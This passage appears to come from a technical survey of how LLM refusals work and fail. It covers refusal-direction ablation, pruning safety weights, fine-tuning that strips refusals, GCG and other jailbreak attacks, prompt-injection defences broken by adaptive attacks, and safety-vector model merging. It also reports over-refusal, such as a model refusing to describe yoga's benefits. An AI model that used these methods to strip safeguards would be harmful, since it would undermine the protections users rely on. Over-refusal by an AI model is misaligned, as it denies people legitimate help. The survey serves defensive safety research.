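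A model may still hold information about the danger while it writes a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless responses become easier to tell apart from the model's activations as the response gets longer. However, the signal is clear only when the researchers insert the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and it is much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the answer. Shallow refusals may therefore result partly from a failure to act on information the model already has.

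### The refusal direction

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is one way the point can move. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights and found that one direction in each model largely controlled refusal. When they removed this direction from the activations, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

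Removing the refusal direction requires access to the model's internals, so a user with only a chat window cannot do it. But Arditi and colleagues found that optimised strings added to a prompt can weaken the direction as the model processes the request. This fits Jain and colleagues' account, in which a successful attack leaves the activations close to those of a safe request.

Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can each control refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for judging a request harmful and for refusing it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal and leave the judgement of harm intact. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines 11 types of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals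 because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. Each type had its own direction, but strengthening any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The differences between directions mostly affected the style of the refusal. Even with several directions, a large part of refusal behaviour still depends on a small part of what the model computes.

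One possible cause is the wording of the training examples. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, starts from the supervised loss on the first token of a refusal. At the last layer, its gradient for training example i is:

g_i = W p_i − w_r

The vector p_i holds the model's current probability for each token, W is the table that links activations to tokens, and w_r is the entry in W for the target token r. If every refusal in the dataset starts with "I", every gradient contains the same term, −w_r, and training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts in roughly the same direction.

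Labunets measures the concentration with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors is spread. For the target tokens alone, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if all the refusals start with the same token, and 16 if they are split equally among 16 starting tokens.

The main test used OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with five sets of refusals, which used 1, 4, 8, 12 and 16 different first tokens, then trained a separate copy of the model on each set until it refused about 60% of the questions. When the first tokens were more varied, the activations were less concentrated, and removing the refusal direction reduced refusals by less.

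This is a second reason to avoid stock phrases, though a weaker one than the false refusals that Kim and Kim traced to them. The model is small, the questions were harmless, and Labunets tested the removal of only one direction, so an attacker who removed several might do better. Labunets also thinks varied openings are unlikely to be a complete defence. But the change takes little work, since a developer only has to vary the wording of the training data.

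### Whether safety has its own place in the weights

If refusal depended on a small, separate part of the model, a developer could protect that part and train the rest freely. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for such a part in the weights of Llama-2's chat models. They found that about 3% of the weights mattered for refusing harmful requests but not much for ordinary tasks. Without these weights, the 7B model complied with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

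The separation holds only for the weights selected in this way. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for safety, including those that ordinary tasks also used, average accuracy fell to about 35%. The model needs many of the same weights to refuse a request as it does to understand one and write a sentence.

Wei and colleagues then froze safety-critical weights and fine-tuned the rest of the model on ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. With 10 examples, freezing the largest share they tried, about two thirds, reduced the attack success rate from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, it reduced the rate only from 94% to 89%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. They counted any response without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, so these rates probably overstate the harm.

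Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, questioned whether safety occupies separate directions. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights. For each, they calculated the safety vector (the difference in weights between the pre-trained model and an aligned or safety-tuned version) and extracted the directions in which the weights had changed most.

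They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each new change that lay along those directions. Compared with an equally large change along random directions, this part improved mathematics more, but it also made harmful training more effective.

In a second experiment, a fifth of the training data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. Training on this mix raised Qwen-2.5 7B's accuracy on a mathematics test from 74% to 81%, and its harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale of 1 to 5. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to filter out the harm by removing the part of the training's change to the model that lay along the safety vector's main directions. This lowered both harmfulness and accuracy. Removing random directions lowered harmfulness at a similar rate and reduced accuracy less.

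They also measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlapped. For the aligned models, the greatest overlap was between harmful training and training on mathematics. This is evidence against a separate safety region, where alignment and harmful training should both have acted, in opposite ways. Similarly, the activations for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently have more in common with each other than with those for a set of mathematics problems.

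In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether protecting the layers where refusal breaks down prevents the damage. They trained six aligned models on up to 100 harmful examples, which almost eliminated refusals. They then copied activations from each original model into its fine-tuned version at a single layer, for every token of the response. This did nothing before a certain layer, but restored refusals from that layer onwards. In Llama-3.1-8B, the change came at layer 15 of 32.

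Freezing the layers identified by that result did not preserve refusals when Lee and colleagues repeated the training on 100 harmful examples. They froze every layer up to the depth they had found, with a small margin for Llama. Llama's refusal rate still fell from between 92% and 96% to between 0% and 1%, and the other five models also stopped refusing almost entirely. The damage had moved to later layers, which could still be trained. In Llama, copying activations now restored refusals only from layer 27 or 28.

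The frozen models were slightly less harmful than the unfrozen ones. Across the six models, the share of responses that a safety classifier rated safe even though they did not refuse rose from 7% to 30%, and most of these contained a legal or ethical warning. Freezing also worked fairly well when a small amount of harmful data got into the training set by accident. When 5% of Llama's training data was harmful, freezing kept the refusal rate at 74% to 92% and still let the model learn its task. At 15% harmful data, the refusal rate fell to 8% to 14%. Freezing might therefore help a company whose data contains a few harmful examples, but an attacker can overcome it by adding more.

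These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Arditi and colleagues and Wei and colleagues showed that removing a small part of a model can stop it refusing, but not that this part is sufficient for refusal or the only point at which refusal can fail. Refusing takes a series of steps through many layers, and breaking any one of them may be enough to prevent it. This is why Lee and colleagues could find a layer where refusals were recoverable and still fail to protect the model by guarding that layer.

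The single refusal direction is harder to reconcile with Ponkshe and colleagues' claim that activations contain no distinct region for safety. Differences in method may explain the conflict. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions that account for most of the variation in activations at the last token of a response, while Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that controls behaviour, using activations from just before the response begins. A direction can strongly affect refusal without accounting for much of the overall variation.

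Given this evidence, a safety vector probably contains a good deal of general ability as well as refusal behaviour. Merging methods that scale it up, or filter another model's changes against it, are therefore likely to affect usefulness too.

### How later fine-tuning weakens refusals

Many companies fine-tune aligned models for their own purposes. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that this can weaken refusals even when the new data is harmless. They trained two models on public datasets of ordinary instructions, making one pass through the data and using the recommended settings for Llama-2. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers given the worst of five harmfulness ratings rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on Dolly instead raised the shares to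 23.9% and 12.1%.

Refusals weakened more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other topics, so an average over all topics can understate the worst losses. With Llama-2, a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further.

Adding safety examples to the new data only partly helped. Mixing 500 of Bianchi and colleagues' examples into Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%. With 1,000 examples, the rate was 22.1%.

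Shallow alignment may explain why fine-tuning can damage safety so quickly. Qi and colleagues (2024) tracked Llama-2-7B-Chat as it was trained on 100 harmful examples. The loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens because safety training had made those tokens least likely. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The researchers argue that early tokens may play a similar role when the new data is harmless.

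They tested this by making the first tokens harder to change. Their loss compares the model in training with the original aligned model at every position t:

L(θ) = − Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log( p_θ(yₜ | x, y_<t) / p_aligned(yₜ | x, y_<t) ) )

At the start of training, every token has the same influence as in ordinary fine-tuning. As a token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model, its influence shrinks, and a larger βₜ makes it shrink faster. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is about 2.7 times as likely as it was in the aligned model, its influence falls to 24% of its starting value if βₜ is 2, and to 95% if βₜ is 0.1.

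For Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of conversations raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the constraint it rose only to 3.2%, and the quality score for the summaries was 50.1 instead of 51.7. On mathematics, ordinary fine-tuning raised attack success only to 3.3%, so the constraint had little safety loss to prevent, and it cut accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma-1.1-7B barely lost any safety on the same harmless datasets even without the constraint, so results from one model are not enough to predict how much safety another will lose or how useful the constraint will be.

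The problem has persisted in newer models. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as they trained it on just 10 harmful examples. Harmful prompts produced less and less activity along the directions associated with refusal, and those directions shifted. Asif and Amiri therefore penalised any change along the original refusal directions when fine-tuning models for ordinary tasks such as mathematics. They report attack success rates close to those of the original aligned models and well below those after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, with competitive performance on the tasks.

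That result is better than Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments would suggest, perhaps because the method trains small edits to the activations rather than changing the weights. Both this method and Qi and colleagues' constraint require the cooperation of whoever trains the model. A company that fine-tunes its own model can use either one, or repair the model afterwards by merging, but someone who wants to remove the refusals will leave the protection out.

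## Training against attacks

The safety datasets described so far contain only disguises that people or models devised before training began. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model as it learns and trains it on the attacks that work. The attacks change as the model changes, as a real attacker's would.

### The worst case and the cost of finding it

Adversarial training is a min-max problem:

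min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_{a ∈ A} L(θ; a(x), y) ]

Here x is a harmful request, y is the refusal the model should give, and A is the set of disguises the attack can try. The inner part searches A for the disguise with the highest loss, the one under which the model is least likely to refuse. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to lower that loss. Suppose three disguises of a request have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 4.0. Ordinary training would lower the average of the three, while adversarial training lowers the 4.0. Once that has dropped to 0.3, the 0.5 becomes the worst case, and the search has to run again because the weights have changed.

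This training protects the model only against disguises in A, and how well it does so is limited by the quality of the search. If a weak search misses the 4.0, the model never trains on it.

The method comes from image recognition, where searching for an attack takes fairly little compute. Pixel values are continuous, so an attacker can use a gradient to adjust every pixel at once. Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so the attacker can only use the gradient to pick out promising replacements, and then has to run the model on each one to see whether it helps. The best-known attack of this kind, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), optimises a short string added to the prompt. Nasr and colleagues report that it takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries in total, for a string of 20 tokens.

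### R2D2: searching for prompts during training

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found that GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion weights. Their training method, R2D2, saves time by never starting the search from scratch. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with the harmful opening that the attack is trying to obtain. At every training step, it does the following:

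1. It draws eight prompts from the pool and improves each with five rounds of GCG against the current model.
2. It computes the losses on the improved prompts and on ordinary conversations, and updates the weights.
3. It returns the improved prompts to the pool, and after every 50 updates it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

The loss has three parts:

L = −log(1 − p_θ(t | x)) − log p_θ(r | x) + L_SFT

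The first term pushes the model away from the harmful opening t. It is 2.3 when the model gives t a probability of 0.9, and almost zero when the probability is 0.01. The second term pulls the model towards a fixed refusal r, and L_SFT is the usual supervised loss on ordinary conversations. The full run of 500 steps took 16 hours on eight A100 chips, or 128 chip-hours. Running GCG from scratch for all 4,000 draws would have taken about 1,300 chip-hours.

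GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 also lowered the success rate of every other attack that Mazeika and colleagues tried. The reduction was smaller for attacks that looked unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which another language model rewrites the prompt in readable English. The researchers concluded that training may need to include several kinds of attack. The model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while a comparable model without the defence scored 6.5. R2D2's fixed refusal may also lead the model to refuse harmless requests, a problem that Kim and Kim traced to stock phrases.

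### Latent adversarial training

The search becomes much cheaper if the attack changes the model's activations instead of the prompt. Activations are continuous, like pixels, so gradients work well on them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, add a small disturbance δ to the activations h(x) that a harmful prompt produces:

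inner step: choose δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, to minimise L(θ; h(x) + δ, harmful answer)

outer step: change θ to minimise L(θ; h(x) + δ, refusal)

The inner step finds the disturbance that makes a harmful answer most likely, and the outer step trains the model to refuse despite it. The limit ε keeps the disturbance small so that the activations stay somewhat realistic. For a 32-layer Llama model, the researchers disturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, and only at the prompt tokens. They also trained on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

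Their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent, compare ordinary refusal training with refusal training plus attacks on the activations and on the input embeddings (the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens). MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Model | PAIR succeeds | Attack supplying the answer's first words succeeds | GCG succeeds | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
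| Original | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 100 | 63.8 |
| Refusal training | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 100 | 63.9 |
| With attacks on activations and embeddings | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 99.8 | 61.3 |

On Llama 2, the same combination matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with less than 1/700 as many forward and backward passes. Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that got past the Llama 3 version.

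The disturbances used in training always steer the model towards one prepared harmful answer per prompt, so the model is repeatedly trained to recover from much the same failure. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this by searching for 64 disturbances at once, without specifying what the model should say. They add each disturbance v_k at layer 10 and measure the average change c_k it causes at layer 20, where they expect the model's choice of behaviour to show. The search maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix C = [c₁, …, c₆₄].

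The nuclear norm is higher when the changes are large and point in different directions. If two disturbances each cause a change of length 3, the norm is about 4.2 when the changes point in the same direction and 6 when they are at right angles. In practice, the disturbances produced different kinds of harmful answer, including role-play, code and other languages. The model is then trained to refuse under all of these disturbances and to answer harmless prompts as it did before.

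The table compares this with the targeted method of Sheshadri and colleagues, which Chen, Wang and colleagues reran. The jailbreak column averages their scores for seven attacks. The scores are a judge's ratings of harmful compliance from 0 to 100, not success rates. False refusals are measured on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | Jailbreak score (lower is better) | False refusals, % | General ability, % |
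|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 29.4 | 5.6 | 79.4 |
| Targeted | 10.2 | 21.5 | 75.1 |
| Target-free | 4.1 | 12.5 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 15.7 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| Targeted | 6.6 | 38.4 | 61.9 |
| Target-free | 4.2 | 19.5 | 63.1 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 50.8 | 1.2 | 58.1 |
| Targeted | 12.7 | 4.7 | 56.8 |
| Target-free | 5.3 | 4.2 | 57.3 |

The target-free method improved most on the targeted method against an attack that hides requests in code. On Llama, the targeted method reduced that attack's score only from 22.3 to 19.2, while the target-free method reduced it to 8.3. In an experiment on Qwen, training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 disturbances worked as well as training on all 512, which supports the explanation that variety matters.

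False refusals are the main drawback of both methods. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama model answered 99.8% of their own harmless requests. But the version that Chen, Wang and colleagues trained refused 38.4% of the harder harmless requests in OR-Bench. Even the target-free method roughly doubled false refusals on Qwen and Llama, and its training data included other OR-Bench prompts, so the rate could be higher on unfamiliar prompts. Chen, Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that disturbing activations explores only states close to the model's normal ones, and real jailbreaks may push the model further away.

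### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, defended models without searching for attacks. They argued that the possible attacks are endless, but that every successful one has to bring the model into an internal state from which it writes harmful text. A developer who disrupts that state wouldn't need to know which prompt led to it.

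Their method runs harmful text and ordinary text through both a frozen copy of the original model and the model in training, then compares the activations h:

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_original(harmful text), h_new(harmful text)))

L_retain = ‖h_original(ordinary text) − h_new(ordinary text)‖

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising it turns the activations for harmful text away from their old direction, so that a harmful answer breaks down into a refusal or incoherent text. The retain loss keeps the activations for other text close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally.

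If a model already refuses harmful requests, including the user's requests in the training data may trigger its refusing state, so that the state the training is meant to disrupt never appears. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone. They also added refusals to the ordinary data so that the model would keep refusing.

In the published results, circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 38.1% to 3.8% across undisguised requests and nine attacks, while the MT-Bench score barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. The success rate of attacks that supply the first words of the answer, which exploit shallow alignment, fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. On Mistral-7B, circuit breakers reduced the average from 76.7% to 9.8%, compared with 31.7% for the R2D2 model on the same attacks.

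Zou and colleagues tested an attack that alters the input embeddings directly, which requires access to the model's weights, and reported a success rate of 9.6% on Llama. Within weeks, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to this type of attack and succeeded every time. Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not apply to attackers who can only write text.

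### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) defends against prompt injection by giving the model separate channels for instructions and data. Ordinary software puts reserved markers between the two and deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker cannot forge the boundary. Fine-tuning then trains the model to ignore instructions that appear in the data.

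Half of the StruQ training examples are ordinary. The other half have an instruction from an unrelated example inserted into the data, sometimes after a fake answer that makes the user's task look finished. The target response always answers the user and ignores any inserted instruction, and training uses the standard supervised loss. Training doesn't include a search for strong attacks, and Chen, Piet and colleagues say their method differs from true adversarial training.

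After training, hand-written injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. Optimised injections succeeded more often, but training still lowered their success rates on Llama, from 97% to 9% for TAP and from 97% to 58% for GCG. Usefulness, as measured by AlpacaEval, barely changed.

*SecAlign* (2024) replaced the supervised loss with DPO, training the model to prefer responses that answer the user over responses that obey the injection. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied this recipe to Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and files. The share of tasks the model completed with no attack present fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign had always placed the injection at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in many agent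 tasks was the user's request.

Meta-SecAlign puts about half the injections at the beginning. It also takes both the preferred and rejected responses from the model itself instead of an older dataset, which avoids training the model to change its style. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%, and task completion rose to 84.5%. The rise seems specific to that model, since completion fell from 89.7% to 87.6% on Qwen3.6-27B. The defence is a LoRA adapter, so a developer can scale it up or down after training, as with a merge coefficient, to trade security against usefulness.

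The original evaluation already showed a weakness to GCG, which succeeded against the 70B model 47.1% of the time on a benchmark where fixed attacks almost never succeeded.

### What happened when attackers adapted

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, among them circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. The other nine relied on special prompts, filters or hidden signals. Some attacks were automated, and others came from an online competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers checked the successful automated attacks by hand, because programs that judge harmfulness make mistakes that automated attacks can exploit.

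| Defence | Attack success rate its developers reported | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 3.8% on average for Llama 3 | 100% on HarmBench |
| StruQ | At most 2% for hand-written injections, 9% to 58% for optimised ones | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% on AgentDojo | 96% on AgentDojo |

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. On a subset of cases that both people and an automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every case. Schwinn was right to doubt circuit breakers, which attackers could defeat without manipulating the embeddings.

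According to Nasr and colleagues, the three trained defences failed because their developers had trained them on fixed or weak attacks. Earlier work on images found the same problem: models trained on a stored set of altered images soon failed against new alterations. Only optimising the attacks during training gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used. Nasr and colleagues add that some of the defences with near-zero attack success rates on fixed tests are among the easiest to break. They advise developers to spend time attacking their own defences by hand and to make it easy for other people to do the same.

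This is strong evidence against the robustness claims but weaker evidence for the explanation, because the experiment never compared fixed training with training that searches for attacks. The 12 defences did not include R2D2 or latent adversarial training. One of them, a detector called Data Sentinel, did have a min-max objective, but the attackers got past it in every case. Searching for attacks during training is evidently not enough if the search is narrower than what a real attacker will try.

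The study also didn't measure how much effort each successful attack took. A defence that fails this test may still stop a casual attacker, but it doesn't justify giving an agent access to a company's email, even if injections fail 98% of the time.

### Defences tested against adaptive attacks in 2026

The Meta-SecAlign team (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues) has accepted the result and now states that its model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". Two follow-up papers from the same research group report much better defences.

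Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, think that part of the trouble lies in how DPO scores a response. A model under attack often does the user's task and the attacker's in the same answer, and a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which half was wrong. In their method, the model writes a response z to an input containing an injection. A frozen copy of the original model then scores every token as if the injection were not there:

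A_t = log p_frozen(z_t | clean input, z_<t) − log p_θ(z_t | injected input, z_<t)

Training makes tokens with a positive A_t more likely and those with a negative A_t less likely. Suppose the model gives the first word of the attacker's task a probability of 0.5, and the frozen copy, which has nothing prompting it to produce that word, gives it 0.001. Then A_t is about −6.2, so training strongly reduces the word's probability. For a word that belongs to the user's task, the two probabilities are similar and A_t is close to zero.

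Peng and colleagues tested three defences on Qwen3.6-27B using PISmith, an attack that trains a separate attacking model against each defence. The attack succeeded in 97.9% of test cases on the undefended model, 94.0% with Meta-SecAlign, 61.2% with reinforcement learning that used one score per response, and 9.0% with SecOPD. General usefulness stayed within a few percentage points of the original model's.

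SecOPD is some evidence against the view that training on fixed attacks can't generalise, because its training injections are simple and fixed. However, the model's responses to them change as it learns, and the feedback on those responses is far more detailed. At least for prompt injection, the training signal seems to matter a great deal, as does the strength of the attacks.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, changed both. They point out that DPO measures progress against the original model's behaviour on the injected input, which is exactly the behaviour the developer wants to get rid of. Their loss measures it against the original model's behaviour on the clean input:

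L = −log σ( β [ log(p_θ(y_w | x_inj) / p_ref(y_w | x_clean)) − log(p_θ(y_l | x_inj) / p_ref(y_l | x_clean)) ] )

As in DPO, y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Each SecPO training step has the same direction as in DPO but a different size. For example, an injection might shift the log-odds between the two responses by 50 in the attacker's favour. With β = 0.1, the strength of the DPO update falls from 0.5 to about 0.007 by the time training has undone this shift, so training on that example almost stops. The strength of the SecPO update is 0.5 at that point, so the model continues learning to reject the injection more firmly.

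SecPO also searches for attacks during training. For each example, another language model proposes injections and revises them based on how the model being trained responds, and that model then trains on the strongest of 240. Compared with Meta-SecAlign, training on these stronger attacks cut attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 across three adaptive attacks. The new loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

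With both changes, the search attack from Nasr and colleagues' study succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B in 8.8% of AgentDojo cases, even with 800 attempts at each. It succeeded in 78.8% when the same model used Meta-SecAlign. The most successful of the three adaptive attacks reached 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. Scores on nine tests of ordinary usefulness did not drop noticeably. This is the best evidence so far that adversarial training can make a language model withstand attackers who adapt. Chawin Sitawarin, an author of *SecPO*, knows the search attack well, having worked on it for Nasr and colleagues' study.

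These results call for some caution because they come from automated attacks, and people did better than automated search in the earlier study. The main tests also assume that the attacker can't use the weights, though Chen, Peng and colleagues have published theirs. They argue that attacks computed from the weights produce unreadable text, which a filter can easily catch. At a rate of 8.8%, a persistent attacker still succeeds in about one case in eleven.

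The success of this training may also depend on the model. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests two methods that train a model to behave the same with and without an attack in its input, one by matching its activations and the other by matching its responses. An attacker trained separately against each of five models broke the undefended versions nearly every time. Matching activations protected most of the models better than matching responses did. On Phi-4-reasoning, matching responses was more robust but made the model worse at ordinary tasks, and on Gemma-4-E4B-it neither method was robust.

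All these gains against adaptive attackers concern prompt injection, which is easier to train against because the developer can delete the injection and see what the model should have done. Deleting the disguise from a jailbreak leaves a harmful request, and someone still has to decide which requests the model should refuse and make sure it answers harmless ones that look similar. The low jailbreak scores of target-free training come from established attacks that were not designed to beat it, the same kind of evidence that circuit breakers had in 2024.

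## Merging a safety-trained model with other models

A developer who has safety-trained a model may also want it to solve mathematics problems or answer clinical questions. Fine-tuning it for the new job can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even if the new data is harmless. If someone has already fine-tuned another copy of the same starting model for that job, the developer can instead merge the two without training data or further training. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) say in *When Skills Meet Safety* that public model hubs host tens of thousands of such merges. Whether a merged model still refuses harmful requests depends on the merging algorithm, how much training changed each model's weights, and how safe the other model was.

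### How the algorithms combine the weights

The two simplest algorithms, linear averaging and task arithmetic, apply the merging formula without processing the task vectors. Averaging two models equally sets both merge coefficients to 0.5, while task arithmetic lets the developer choose them.

In an example model with four weights, safety fine-tuning changes the weights by (0.40, −0.30, 0.02, 0.00), and fine-tuning for a task changes them by (−0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06). Averaging the two changes gives (0.40 − 0.05)/2 = 0.175 for the first weight, (−0.30 + 0.10)/2 = −0.10 for the second, and (0.175, −0.10, 0.05, 0.03) overall. The second weight keeps only a third of its safety change, because averaging halves that change to −0.15 and the opposing task change, also halved, cancels 0.05 of it.

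SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) treats each model's weights as an arrow and moves along the arc between two arrows instead of cutting straight across. If a and b are the two sets of weights and Ω is the angle between them, the point a fraction t of the way along is:

SLERP(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] a + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] b

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) preserves length. The plain average of two vectors of length 1 at right angles has a length of 0.71, while their SLERP midpoint has a length of 1. But fine-tuning changes a model's weights so little that the weight vectors of two fine-tuned versions usually point in almost the same direction, so SLERP and averaging give nearly the same result.

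TIES is meant to stop the models' changes from cancelling each other. It has three steps:

1. In each task vector, keep the largest changes by absolute size and set the rest to zero.
2. At each position, add up the changes that remain. The sign of the total becomes the sign of the merged change.
3. At each position, average the remaining changes that have this sign and ignore any that have the opposite sign.

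In the example, keeping the largest half of each vector leaves (0.40, −0.30, 0, 0) for safety and (0, 0.10, 0.08, 0) for the task. The two vectors conflict only at the second weight, where −0.30 and 0.10 add up to −0.20. Because this sum is negative, TIES keeps the −0.30 and discards the 0.10. The result is (0.40, −0.30, 0.08, 0), which a developer can multiply by a coefficient before adding it to the base.

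DARE randomly thins the task vectors before merging. It sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, one possible draw turns the safety vector into (0.80, 0.00, 0.04, 0.00). Each change keeps its original value on average, and most of the random errors cancel because each output of a layer sums over thousands of weights. The thinned vectors also overlap less, so they conflict at fewer positions. DARE-TIES thins the vectors with DARE, then applies the sign rule from TIES.

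| Four-weight example | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety vector | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Task vector | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Equal averaging | 0.175 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Task arithmetic, both coefficients 1 | 0.35 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| TIES, largest half kept | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

TIES keeps both large safety changes in full but only one of the task's four changes. It keeps more of the safety vector because that vector is longer (0.50, compared with 0.15 for the task vector). TIES treats safety and task vectors alike, so a mathematics model with larger changes would override refusals in the same way.

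### When refusal overwrites a finer safety skill

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) found this size effect in a real model. They trained two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small aligned model from Google. They trained one to refuse, using about 262,000 WildJailbreak examples. They trained the other to grade how harmful a medical prompt is on a scale from 0 to 3, using about 9,000 examples from the CARES dataset. A medical service could use both skills to refuse dangerous requests and send borderline ones to a person for review.

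They merged the two copies in four ways, always with equal weighting. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Harm grades correct | Disguised harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading model | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
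| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The grading model's 0.8% in the second column is less alarming than it looks, because the test counts only refusals and the model was trained to output a grade instead.

All four merges kept most of the refusals but lost nearly all of the grading ability. Even the linear merge did worse than the 25% expected from guessing at random among four grades, probably because it often gave no usable grade. Compared with the refusal model, it answered 7 percentage points more of the harmless prompts but refused 7 points fewer of the attacks. Halving the refusal update might have had this effect on its own. Merging the refusal model with the original Gemma would have tested that, but Choudhary and colleagues did not include such a merge.

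The task vectors from the two fine-tuning runs were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.011, so the runs had not pulled the weights in opposite directions overall. The refusal changes were much larger, with a length of 0.84 to 1.41 in each layer, compared with 0.20 to 0.35 for the grading changes. Vectors at right angles can still have opposite signs at many individual positions, and the refusal model's sign prevailed in 73.5% of those conflicts. The models merged with TIES and DARE-TIES, which both use the sign rule, lost the grading completely.

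SLERP did no better than averaging because the software that Choudhary and colleagues used, mergekit, switches from SLERP to a weighted average when the cosine between two models' weights exceeds 0.9995. In every layer, each fine-tuned model's weights had a cosine above 0.99987 with the original's, an angle of less than one degree.

They also looked for the damage in the attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens. They disabled heads and found that the grading model needed 76 of its 104. The merged models each still needed between 49% and 65% of those 76 heads, but none of them could grade. A developer therefore can't confirm that a skill has survived merging by checking that the relevant components are still in use.

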